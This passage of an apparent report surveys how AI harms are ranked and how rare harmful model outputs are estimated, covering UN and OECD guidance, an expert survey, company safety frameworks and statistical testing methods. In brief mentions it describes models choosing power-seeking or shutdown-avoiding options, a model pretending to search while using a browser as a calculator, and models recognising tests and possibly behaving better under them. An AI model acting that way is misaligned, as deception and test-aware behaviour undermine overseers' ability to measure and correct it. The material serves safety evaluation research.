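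AI also lacks much of what makes the method work for reactors. Engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and they can calculate a plant's reliability from its parts. Nobody can yet split a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour may change when a developer trains it further, and it may fail in ways no one has mapped. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They also point out that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because it may have dangerous abilities that testers failed to bring out.

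The framework deals with this by requiring assessors to record their reasoning. If two teams' estimates of a risk differ by a factor of a thousand, they can at least find the step where they diverge. But the records do not supply the missing failure rates, and the estimate for a harm that has never happened still depends mostly on expert judgement.

### The UN rule and the OECD's guidance

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to all companies and include a rule for ranking harms that largely avoids the need to know how likely each harm is. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with all its effects on human rights at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. The principle does not tell companies to discount a severe harm because it is unlikely.

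Principle 24 also considers whether delay would make a harm permanent, which severity scores usually miss. Suppose a faulty AI system cancels a family's welfare payments. If officials notice within a week, they can restore the money and little is lost. But if the family is evicted a month later, a back payment will not return the home. A company that follows Principle 24 should therefore deal with some moderate harms quickly, before they become permanent.

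In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD* calls it the first voluntary, internationally recognised framework for managing risk along the whole AI supply chain, from mining minerals to the effects on users. The OECD tells companies to rank harms by significance, which depends on severity and likelihood. It judges severity by the usual three factors, which it calls scale, scope and irremediability. Its examples include the use of AI to make explicit images of a person for harassment and blackmail (scale) and a system whose biased recommendations cut off aid to thousands of families (scope).

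These factors do not exclude harms with a single victim. The blackmail example would fall far below every numerical threshold in company policies and American law, but the OECD presents it as a harm of significant scale.

An OECD glossary describes the organisation's guidelines for business and the UN principles as aligned, but the two can rank harms differently because of how they treat likelihood. A very severe but very unlikely harm goes first under the wording of Principle 24, whereas under the OECD's guidance it may come after a milder harm that is almost certain. The OECD discusses this pair and expects a company to monitor both harms and respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". The guidance has no formula for weighing severity against likelihood, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite rankings. Instead, it encourages companies to consult the people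 affected and publish their criteria.

A severity ranking may depend more on whose losses it counts than on the formula it uses. The glossary describes risk as outward-facing, meaning harm to people, society and the environment. A company that measured severity by its own fines and lawsuits would give a low rank to harms suffered by people who cannot afford to sue.

Civil society's main complaint is that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers and the environment. OECD Watch, an international network of campaign groups, makes this criticism in its statement *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, though it finds the guidance useful. The omission is serious in a guide to ranking harms because companies tend to rank only the harms they have already thought of.

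### Whether severity deserves extra weight

Principle 24 ranks grave harms higher than their expected harm alone would justify. Several reasons support this, and each has a serious objection.

One reason to rank harms by severity is that some are irreversible, which rules out learning by trial and error. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, but that an AI-enabled biological weapon or the loss of control over an autonomous system might leave little opportunity to learn. It therefore seems reasonable to give up something to keep the option of correcting mistakes.

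In principle, the estimate of a harm's damage should already account for irreversibility. Compare an outage that costs €1 million and is over in a day with a leak of medical records that costs the patients €1 million a year for 50 years. The two harms look equal if only the first year is counted. Over all 50 years the leak is fifty times worse, and adding a further penalty because it is permanent would count the same loss twice. Caution can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a useful medical system is held back for more tests. In practice, however, estimates often stop at the immediate damage, and ranking irreversible harms higher partly corrects for this.

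Another reason is that people estimate heavy tails badly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few enormous events account for much of the total damage. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event causes more than x units of damage is

P(damage > x) = x^(−α), for x of at least 1

where the exponent α describes how quickly large events become rare. When α is above 1, the average damage is α/(α − 1). With α = 1.1 the average is 11, and half of it comes from events with more than 1,000 units of damage, which are only about one event in 2,000. An analyst with 200 past incidents would most likely have seen none of these.

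More careful statistics can still leave the average very uncertain. An analyst who knew that the damage followed this distribution could estimate α from the 200 incidents, typically with an error of about 0.08. That error is enough to move the estimated average from 11 down to under 7 or up to about 50. If α were 1 or less, there would be no finite average. The number of people and the amount of property limit real damage, but that limit may be so far beyond anything on record that it hardly helps in estimating the average.

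Defenders of expected harm answer that their measure already counts rare catastrophes. They argue that if these catastrophes make up half of expected harm, they should get half the weight, and that bad estimates should be improved. When no data exist, people may also overestimate a catastrophe's probability because of a vivid story about it.

This objection has a more troubling version. Suppose someone claims a model has a one in a trillion chance per year of killing all eight billion people. The expected harm is 0.008 deaths a year, less than that of many household products. If the person adds that extinction would also prevent ten quadrillion future lives, the expected loss becomes 10,000 lives a year. This risk would then take priority over most of the harms a developer can observe, even though nobody could measure its probability. Anyone could use the same argument to claim the next year's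 budget by imagining a larger loss.

This is already a problem with expected harm, and giving severity extra weight makes it worse. Developers could ignore probabilities below some minimum, but if a hundred developers each ignored a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the combined risk would be about 1%. A better solution is to ask for evidence of a mechanism, as OpenAI does with its plausibility criterion, and to limit the share of effort that goes to dangers supported only by argument. Developers would still have to decide where to set the limit under either approach.

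One moral argument for putting severity first does not depend on estimates. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people think the rescuers should free him at once, however many viewers are watching. The underlying idea, which philosophers call limited aggregation, is that small losses to many people cannot outweigh a very large loss to one person, although losses of similar size can be added together.

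This can change decisions about AI systems. Suppose that a filter prevents one death a year but wrongly blocks ten million users, who each lose five minutes, or about 95 years in total. If the person who would have died had 40 years left, someone who simply adds up the time would remove the filter. A believer in limited aggregation would keep it, because no user has a complaint comparable to that of the person who dies.

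The best objection is based on what users would choose before anyone knows who will die. If the risk is spread evenly, each of the ten million users faces a one in ten million chance of death. Many would accept that to save five minutes, just as people accept the risk of driving to a shop for a pint of milk. If all of them would sensibly choose to remove the filter, it is hard to say on whose behalf the developer keeps it. The objection is weaker when the risk falls on people who gain nothing from the system, such as the victims of an epidemic that somebody else's chatbot helped to start.

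Limited aggregation also gives less support to a focus on catastrophes than it first appears to. It gives priority to the person who stands to lose the most, and someone who dies alone loses as much as someone who dies with thousands. A developer who took the argument seriously would rank a teenager's suicide near the top, along with an engineered epidemic, and would have little reason to use a threshold of 50 deaths.

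Some safety regulators have gone further and required large accidents to be disproportionately rare. Under a guideline that Dutch planning policy has used for hazardous industrial sites, the yearly chance of an accident with N or more deaths should be no higher than 0.001/N². Multiplying the number of deaths by 10 therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 100.

| Deaths (N) | Highest yearly chance | Chance multiplied by N |
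|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

Under the Dutch limit, the last column falls by a factor of ten with each row, whereas a limit that treated every death alike would keep it constant. The reason is that a large accident can overwhelm hospitals, wipe out a whole community and destroy public trust, so a thousand deaths at once may do more damage than a thousand on separate days.

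The objection is that following the rule can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator has money for one improvement. The first would remove a one in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident with ten deaths, saving 0.01 lives a year on average. The second would remove a one in a million yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths, saving 0.001. The small accident's probability is 100 times its limit and the large one's is 1,000 times its limit, so a regulator following the rule would choose the second improvement, even though the first would save ten times as many people. If large accidents do extra damage, a regulator can estimate that damage and add it to the total without squaring the number of deaths.

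For AI, the limit would also be impossible to verify. At a million deaths, it would be a probability of one in a quadrillion per year, and no conceivable test could show that a model meets it. A developer would have to ignore the rule or never release anything.

Irreversibility and heavy tails are therefore good reasons to distrust low estimates of expected harm, and to rank grave harms higher than the raw test results suggest. They do not show that severity matters in its own right. Only the moral argument and the Dutch limit require a developer to accept more total harm to avoid the worst harms, and reasonable people disagree about that trade-off.

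### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

When records are missing, researchers can ask experts to judge severity. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed the three rounds held between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

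For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five severity levels to show how bad they thought the harm would be within five years. The scale describes each level for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
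| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

They answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

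| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

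For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if nothing changed. With mitigations, five risks remained at that level: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality. No risk fell below 5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary for general readers, says that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

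False information is only 0.05 points behind dangerous capabilities on average severity in the table, but its chance of catastrophe is little more than half as large. The average treats the five levels as equally spaced, like the ratings in failure mode and effects analysis, so moving ten percentage points from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises it by 0.1, the same as moving ten points from "negligible" to "minor". The chance of catastrophe is more useful for a developer who puts severe harms first. However, the 95% confidence intervals for false information (8.9% to 18.1%) and dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlap slightly on this measure, and the order of the top few risks is far from certain.

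The percentages themselves are less trustworthy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are specialists in AI risk with no forecasting record, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but those are for a disaster with 800 million deaths instead of one million, which explains part of the gap. The panel's estimates were within about a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This supports the general size of the numbers, but an estimate of 20% could still be too high by enough that it should be 2%.

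Financial losses can reach the scale's "catastrophic" level more easily than deaths can. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per life, whereas the US Department of Transportation has used more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year. An expert who added up cybercrime losses of $20 billion a year would still reach the catastrophic level within the five years, even with no deaths. Raising the threshold also left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

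Other levels are also uneven. "Severe" covers everything from a hundred deaths to a million, a range too broad for deciding which of two severe harms to address first. The experts also disagreed most about the tails, where a severity-first ranking depends on agreement. Combining the 18 probabilities into a total would be a mistake because several of the risks overlap, and the same event could count under three or four headings. A figure such as an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, which would follow from 18 risks with a 10% chance each, assumes that the risks are independent.

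The severity ranking differed from the experts' personal worries. When they picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, unhealthy reliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. The category includes emotional dependence and reliance on a chatbot in a medical emergency, which harm one person at a time. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have considered factors the severity scale does not measure.

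A ranking by severity also does not show where effort would do the most good, and the study did not cover which safeguards work. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but can do little alone about an AI race or the concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues therefore look to competition policy and other public measures for some of the most persistent risks.

### How companies set their priorities

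Developers say little in their documents about how they rank risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published an assessment of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

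Scores on the criterion for prioritising the most severe and probable risks ranged from 0% to 75%. Cohere scored highest on this criterion but lowest overall. Its framework describes how staff identify risks from a model's capabilities and then rate the likelihood and severity of each from low to very high, which is essentially a risk matrix. NVIDIA goes further and defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability. Stelling and colleagues call this sophisticated, but it has the same form as the product in failure mode and effects analysis. Unless NVIDIA's staff treat the most severe harms separately, a rare disaster could rank below a routine fault in the same way.

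No company publishes severity and probability scores for its risk scenarios, so outsiders cannot check the rankings. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, usually some combination of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and most do not explain why they chose these and left out others. Meta and OpenAI do not say which of their criteria the excluded risks fail. No company states how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. xAI comes closest on severity, with a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but it gives no probability.

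Cohere does explain why it excludes nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously. It says the research on them is immature. Excluding them helps keep speculative dangers from absorbing all the effort, but it also means that grave harms get less attention when they are poorly understood. That is a poor rule when rare, extreme events could account for much of the total harm.

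The scores measure what companies have written down. A firm may rank its risks carefully in private, or publish a good procedure and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues also chose the criteria and weights, and SaferAI helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they assessed. But these limitations hardly affect the starkest result. Companies have to identify risks before they can rank them, and all twelve scored 10% or less on having a process for discovering kinds of risk that are not yet on their lists.

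## Estimating rare harms from limited tests

Ranking harms by expected damage requires a probability for each one. For the gravest harms, the only direct evidence is often a test in which nothing went wrong. Such a test proves less than most people expect, but researchers have recently found ways to learn more from the same number of queries.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of requests, and that a tester sends n independent requests and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as compatible with the result if that chance is at least 5%. The highest compatible rate is then

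p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of failure-free trials needed: 29 to put the failure rate below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%. The rule has a long history in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding there is no risk.

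If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the model then handles 100 million similar requests, anywhere from zero to about 30,000 failures would be consistent with the test results. Lowering that upper limit to one failure would take 300 million tests without a failure, three times the number of requests in the deployment.

The rule works much better for common failures than for rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass all 520 about 95% of the time.

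Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum for a benchmark and considers a tester who wants to know whether a model's failure rate is p or half of p. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no failures would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

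All of these figures assume independent requests. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. For prompts in families of m, with a correlation of ρ between results within a family, the standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the 30,000 possible failures become roughly 100,000. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found none that included the information needed to make this correction.

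Most tests reveal some failures, which the developer fixes. The remaining worry is about kinds of failure that nobody has seen. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple estimate of how often new kinds will appear. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 test sessions with a coding agent reveal 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, about 1.2% of future sessions should reveal a new kind.

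Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. A tester who recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every batch, and stops as soon as it looks good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for the bound to look good by luck. Li and colleagues' bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

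This bound is a problem for estimating severe harms because it applies equally to all unseen failures, from a misnamed file to a deleted customer database. A tester could count only the severe failures, but even if none appear in n tests, the bound cannot be much lower than 3/n.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

The rule of three treats all clean answers alike. But a query the model refuses 99 times in 100 is more worrying than one it would refuse a million times in a row, and a single answer to each cannot distinguish them. Jones and colleagues built a four-step forecasting method on this difference.

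1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model's answer to that query shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. Among n queries, the highest score should lie roughly where the line reaches a share of 1/n.

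The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. According to its central theorem, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions, even if the draws themselves follow some other distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores belong to the Gumbel family, in which the logarithm of the share in the tail falls along a nearly straight line. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, but the fact that the forecasts often work supports it better.

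Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −log₁₀ p for the worst query by the same proportion. (If p is one in a million, −log₁₀ p is 6.) The table shows an invented case in which each reduction is one third.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
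| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But a deployment with a million queries is forecast to include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which amounts to drawing a bell curve through all the scores, so the many ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

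The table converts the average errors, which were reported in powers of ten, into factors, so "50 times" means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Error with the fitted tail | Error with the log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 (about 50 times) | 2.4 (about 240 times) |
| Share of queries above a set danger level | 0.8 (about 6 times) | 3.7 (about 4,500 times) |
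| Chance of at least one harmful output in n queries | 1.3 (about 20 times) | 2.5 (about 330 times) |

The fitted tail is clearly better, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have missed by a factor of more than 1,000. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. The fitted tail also errs on the safe side more often, giving too low a figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

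Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any answers. In a more realistic trial, they sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a key term appeared. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst one in the test. The trial was easier, however, because the forecasts covered at most 100 times as many queries as the test.

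The method also worked for a model's own misbehaviour. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead it to choose the bad option were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal model. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

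Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, but real deployments require far longer extrapolations. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries a day is a factor of a million. They expect the line to extend smoothly, and it may, but over that distance small errors in its slope have large effects. In the invented example, a query that gets a harmful answer at least half the time should occur about once in 2.4 billion queries. If −log₁₀ p shrank by a quarter at each step instead of a third, such a query would occur once in a trillion.

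### Estimating the risk of a single query

The computation needed for the first step limits the whole approach. A model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways, so the probability of any one wording understates the danger. Sampling can measure the total probability across all wordings, but it is slow when harmful answers are rare.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how rare harmful answers are. They asked five small open models 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. For each question, they recorded the model's answer with randomness switched off, then sampled 10,000 answers with it on.

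| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one fixed answer | Questions with a harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 look equally safe when judged on one answer per question, but not when judged on thousands. Larger and newer models may do better than the models tested. The experiment took more than three million answers per model, too many to repeat for every new version.

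To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more readily, take samples from that version, and correct for the difference:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model labels the answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the less safe version does.

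Suppose that the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the less safe version gives one once in five. For simplicity, assume each harmful answer is 2,000 times more likely under the less safe version, so it gets a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 samples from the less safe version will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100/2,000 divided by 500, which is one in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 samples from the original model would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

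Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by steering. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove it while the model writes. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the original model's, and the estimate becomes erratic. The researchers therefore search for the setting with the smallest error. They can also blend in the original model or switch back to it after the first few words.

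The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and saved the most samples where the bad behaviour was rarest. But a brute-force run of 10,000 samples cannot check probabilities much below one in 10,000. Some of the estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no feasible number of samples could confirm. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics to the same problem, although Angell and colleagues say its experiments measured the readability of simple stories.

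Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on closed models without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that do not reason before answering.

Even a precise estimate of the risk from one query may be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without any attempt at a jailbreak. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer, but one rewording of the question raised the chance to 19%.

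### The chance that one of many queries is dangerous

Because wording matters so much, a developer needs to know how risk varies over the queries that users might send. Let τ be a danger level, such as a 1% chance of a harmful answer, and let P(risk ≤ τ) be the share of queries at or below it. If n queries arrive independently, the chance that at least one of them exceeds the danger level is

1 − P(risk ≤ τ)ⁿ

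| Share of queries at or below τ | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A query can exceed the danger level without having produced a harmful answer. If τ is 1%, such a query may need 100 attempts to produce one, so the risk is small when a user asks once but much larger when someone keeps trying.

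Angell and colleagues pooled the 7,725 rewritten questions, used a random 30% to estimate P(risk ≤ τ), and predicted the worst case among the rest. The predictions were close at several danger levels. But this test was easy compared with predicting the worst case on a new topic, because almost every "unseen" query was a rewording of one already measured. Each question had 25 versions, and the chance that none of them fell in the 30% is about one in 7,500.

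The formula can also underestimate the risk of severe harm. Angell and colleagues estimate P(risk ≤ τ) as the share of measured queries at or below τ, without fitting a tail. If none of the roughly 2,300 measured queries exceeds τ, that share is 100% and the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of future queries. By the rule of three, up to 0.13% of queries could still exceed τ. The chance of at least one such query among the 5,400 remaining could then be as high as 99.9%.

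The fitted tail that Jones and colleagues use is meant for this situation, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates, which take less compute, as its input. The combination looks promising because the methods complement each other, but nobody appears to have tested it at the scale of a real deployment.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

All of these calculations assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Kaur shows that without some assumption like this, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur also compared the wording of two adversarial benchmarks with that of 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble those of real attackers, but no large public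 collection of attacks exists to check this.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by testing on past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same count on real traffic and compare the results.

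Across three releases, most forecasts were within two to five times the real rates. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the live system, which engineers can reduce.

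Tests built from real conversations are also harder for the model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a forecast of harm based on that test will be too low.

Simulated deployment does not reliably detect the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They could reliably detect failures only down to about 0.003% of traffic. At a billion queries a day, a failure just below that limit would occur almost 30,000 times daily.

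### Adaptive attackers and unreliable graders

Attackers choose and reword their requests, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use may be common for them. Once someone posts a successful prompt online, thousands of others can copy it. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and the rewordings in Angell and colleagues' experiment were ordinary paraphrases. Their forecasts are therefore better suited to predicting accidents and casual misuse than determined attacks.

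Testers who adapt their prompts cannot use the rule of three in the usual way either. As Kaur notes, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the previous answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. This is one reason developers also use adversarial testing, which does not estimate how often a failure occurs.

Graders' mistakes also distort the estimate. If a grader recognises only a share s of harmful answers, the upper limit on the true failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/(n × s), not 3/n. With a grader that catches one harmful answer in ten, the 30,000 failures compatible with 10,000 clean tests become 300,000. False alarms make failures look more common than they are. If the true rate is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a million answers will produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real case. Human reviewers can check the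 flagged answers, and Li and colleagues have extended their method to combine an automated judge with a smaller number of trusted labels.

Graders may well be least reliable on the most severe harms. Few people can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, whereas almost anyone can recognise a threatening letter. Jones and colleagues checked answers for a key term, but an answer can contain the term and be wrong in every other respect. Williams and colleagues' graders identify deception by looking for intent in the model's written reasoning, and future models may not reason so openly.

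### From harmful outputs to real damage

Even a perfect forecast of harmful outputs would not be a forecast of harm. *R-BED* separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that harm follows once it has failed. For a given kind of failure, the expected damage is

number of requests × chance of a harmful output × chance that the output leads to harm × damage if it does

The rule of three and both forecasting methods estimate only how often harmful outputs occur, which is the product of the first two factors. Two hypothetical cases show how much the other factors matter.

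| | Fake restaurant reviews | Help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per year | 30,000 | 3 |
| Chance that one leads to harm | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage if it does | €1,000 | €100 billion |
| Expected damage per year | €3 million | €30 million |

The weapon case has 10,000 times fewer harmful outputs but ten times the expected damage. If the chance that an answer leads to an attack were one in a million, the expected damage would fall to €300,000 and the reviews would rank higher. The ranking depends on that chance, which none of these tests measure.

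The experiments include both grave and minor outputs. StrongREJECT contains a request for help with posting fake reviews of a rival bar, and Angell and colleagues count a harmful answer to it the same as one about poison. Some of Jones and colleagues' target sentences, such as one naming the plant that ricin comes from, state facts found in any encyclopaedia, so a model that produced them would break its rules without helping anyone much.

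Kaur compares harmful outputs to surrogate endpoints in medicine, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts that outcome. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a trial showed that some of these drugs increased deaths.

For an agent, a developer can study part of the missing step from failure to harm in a closed copy of the real environment. *R-BED* recommends running the same tests with a control switched on and off to compare how often a failure leads to harm. For example, a backup can prevent most of the damage from an agent deleting a database, even though it does not stop the deletion. Misuse is harder to study because the outcome depends on what a person does with the answer over weeks or months, and on the unknown number of people who would attempt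 an attack.

Frequency estimates are more useful for comparing two versions of the same model, because much of what is unknown cancels out. If a new safeguard cuts the number of harmful answers about weapons to a tenth, and nothing else changes, the expected damage also falls to a tenth, whatever it was before. The comparison fails if the safeguard mainly stops curious teenagers, while the few people able to use the answers still get them.

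## Red-teaming for the worst case

Frequency estimates are a poor guide to what determined attackers will do, so developers also use worst-case red-teaming. Testers look for the most damaging result that an adversary or a failing model could produce, giving more weight to the severity of the worst failure than to how often the model fails.

### Average scores and worst outcomes

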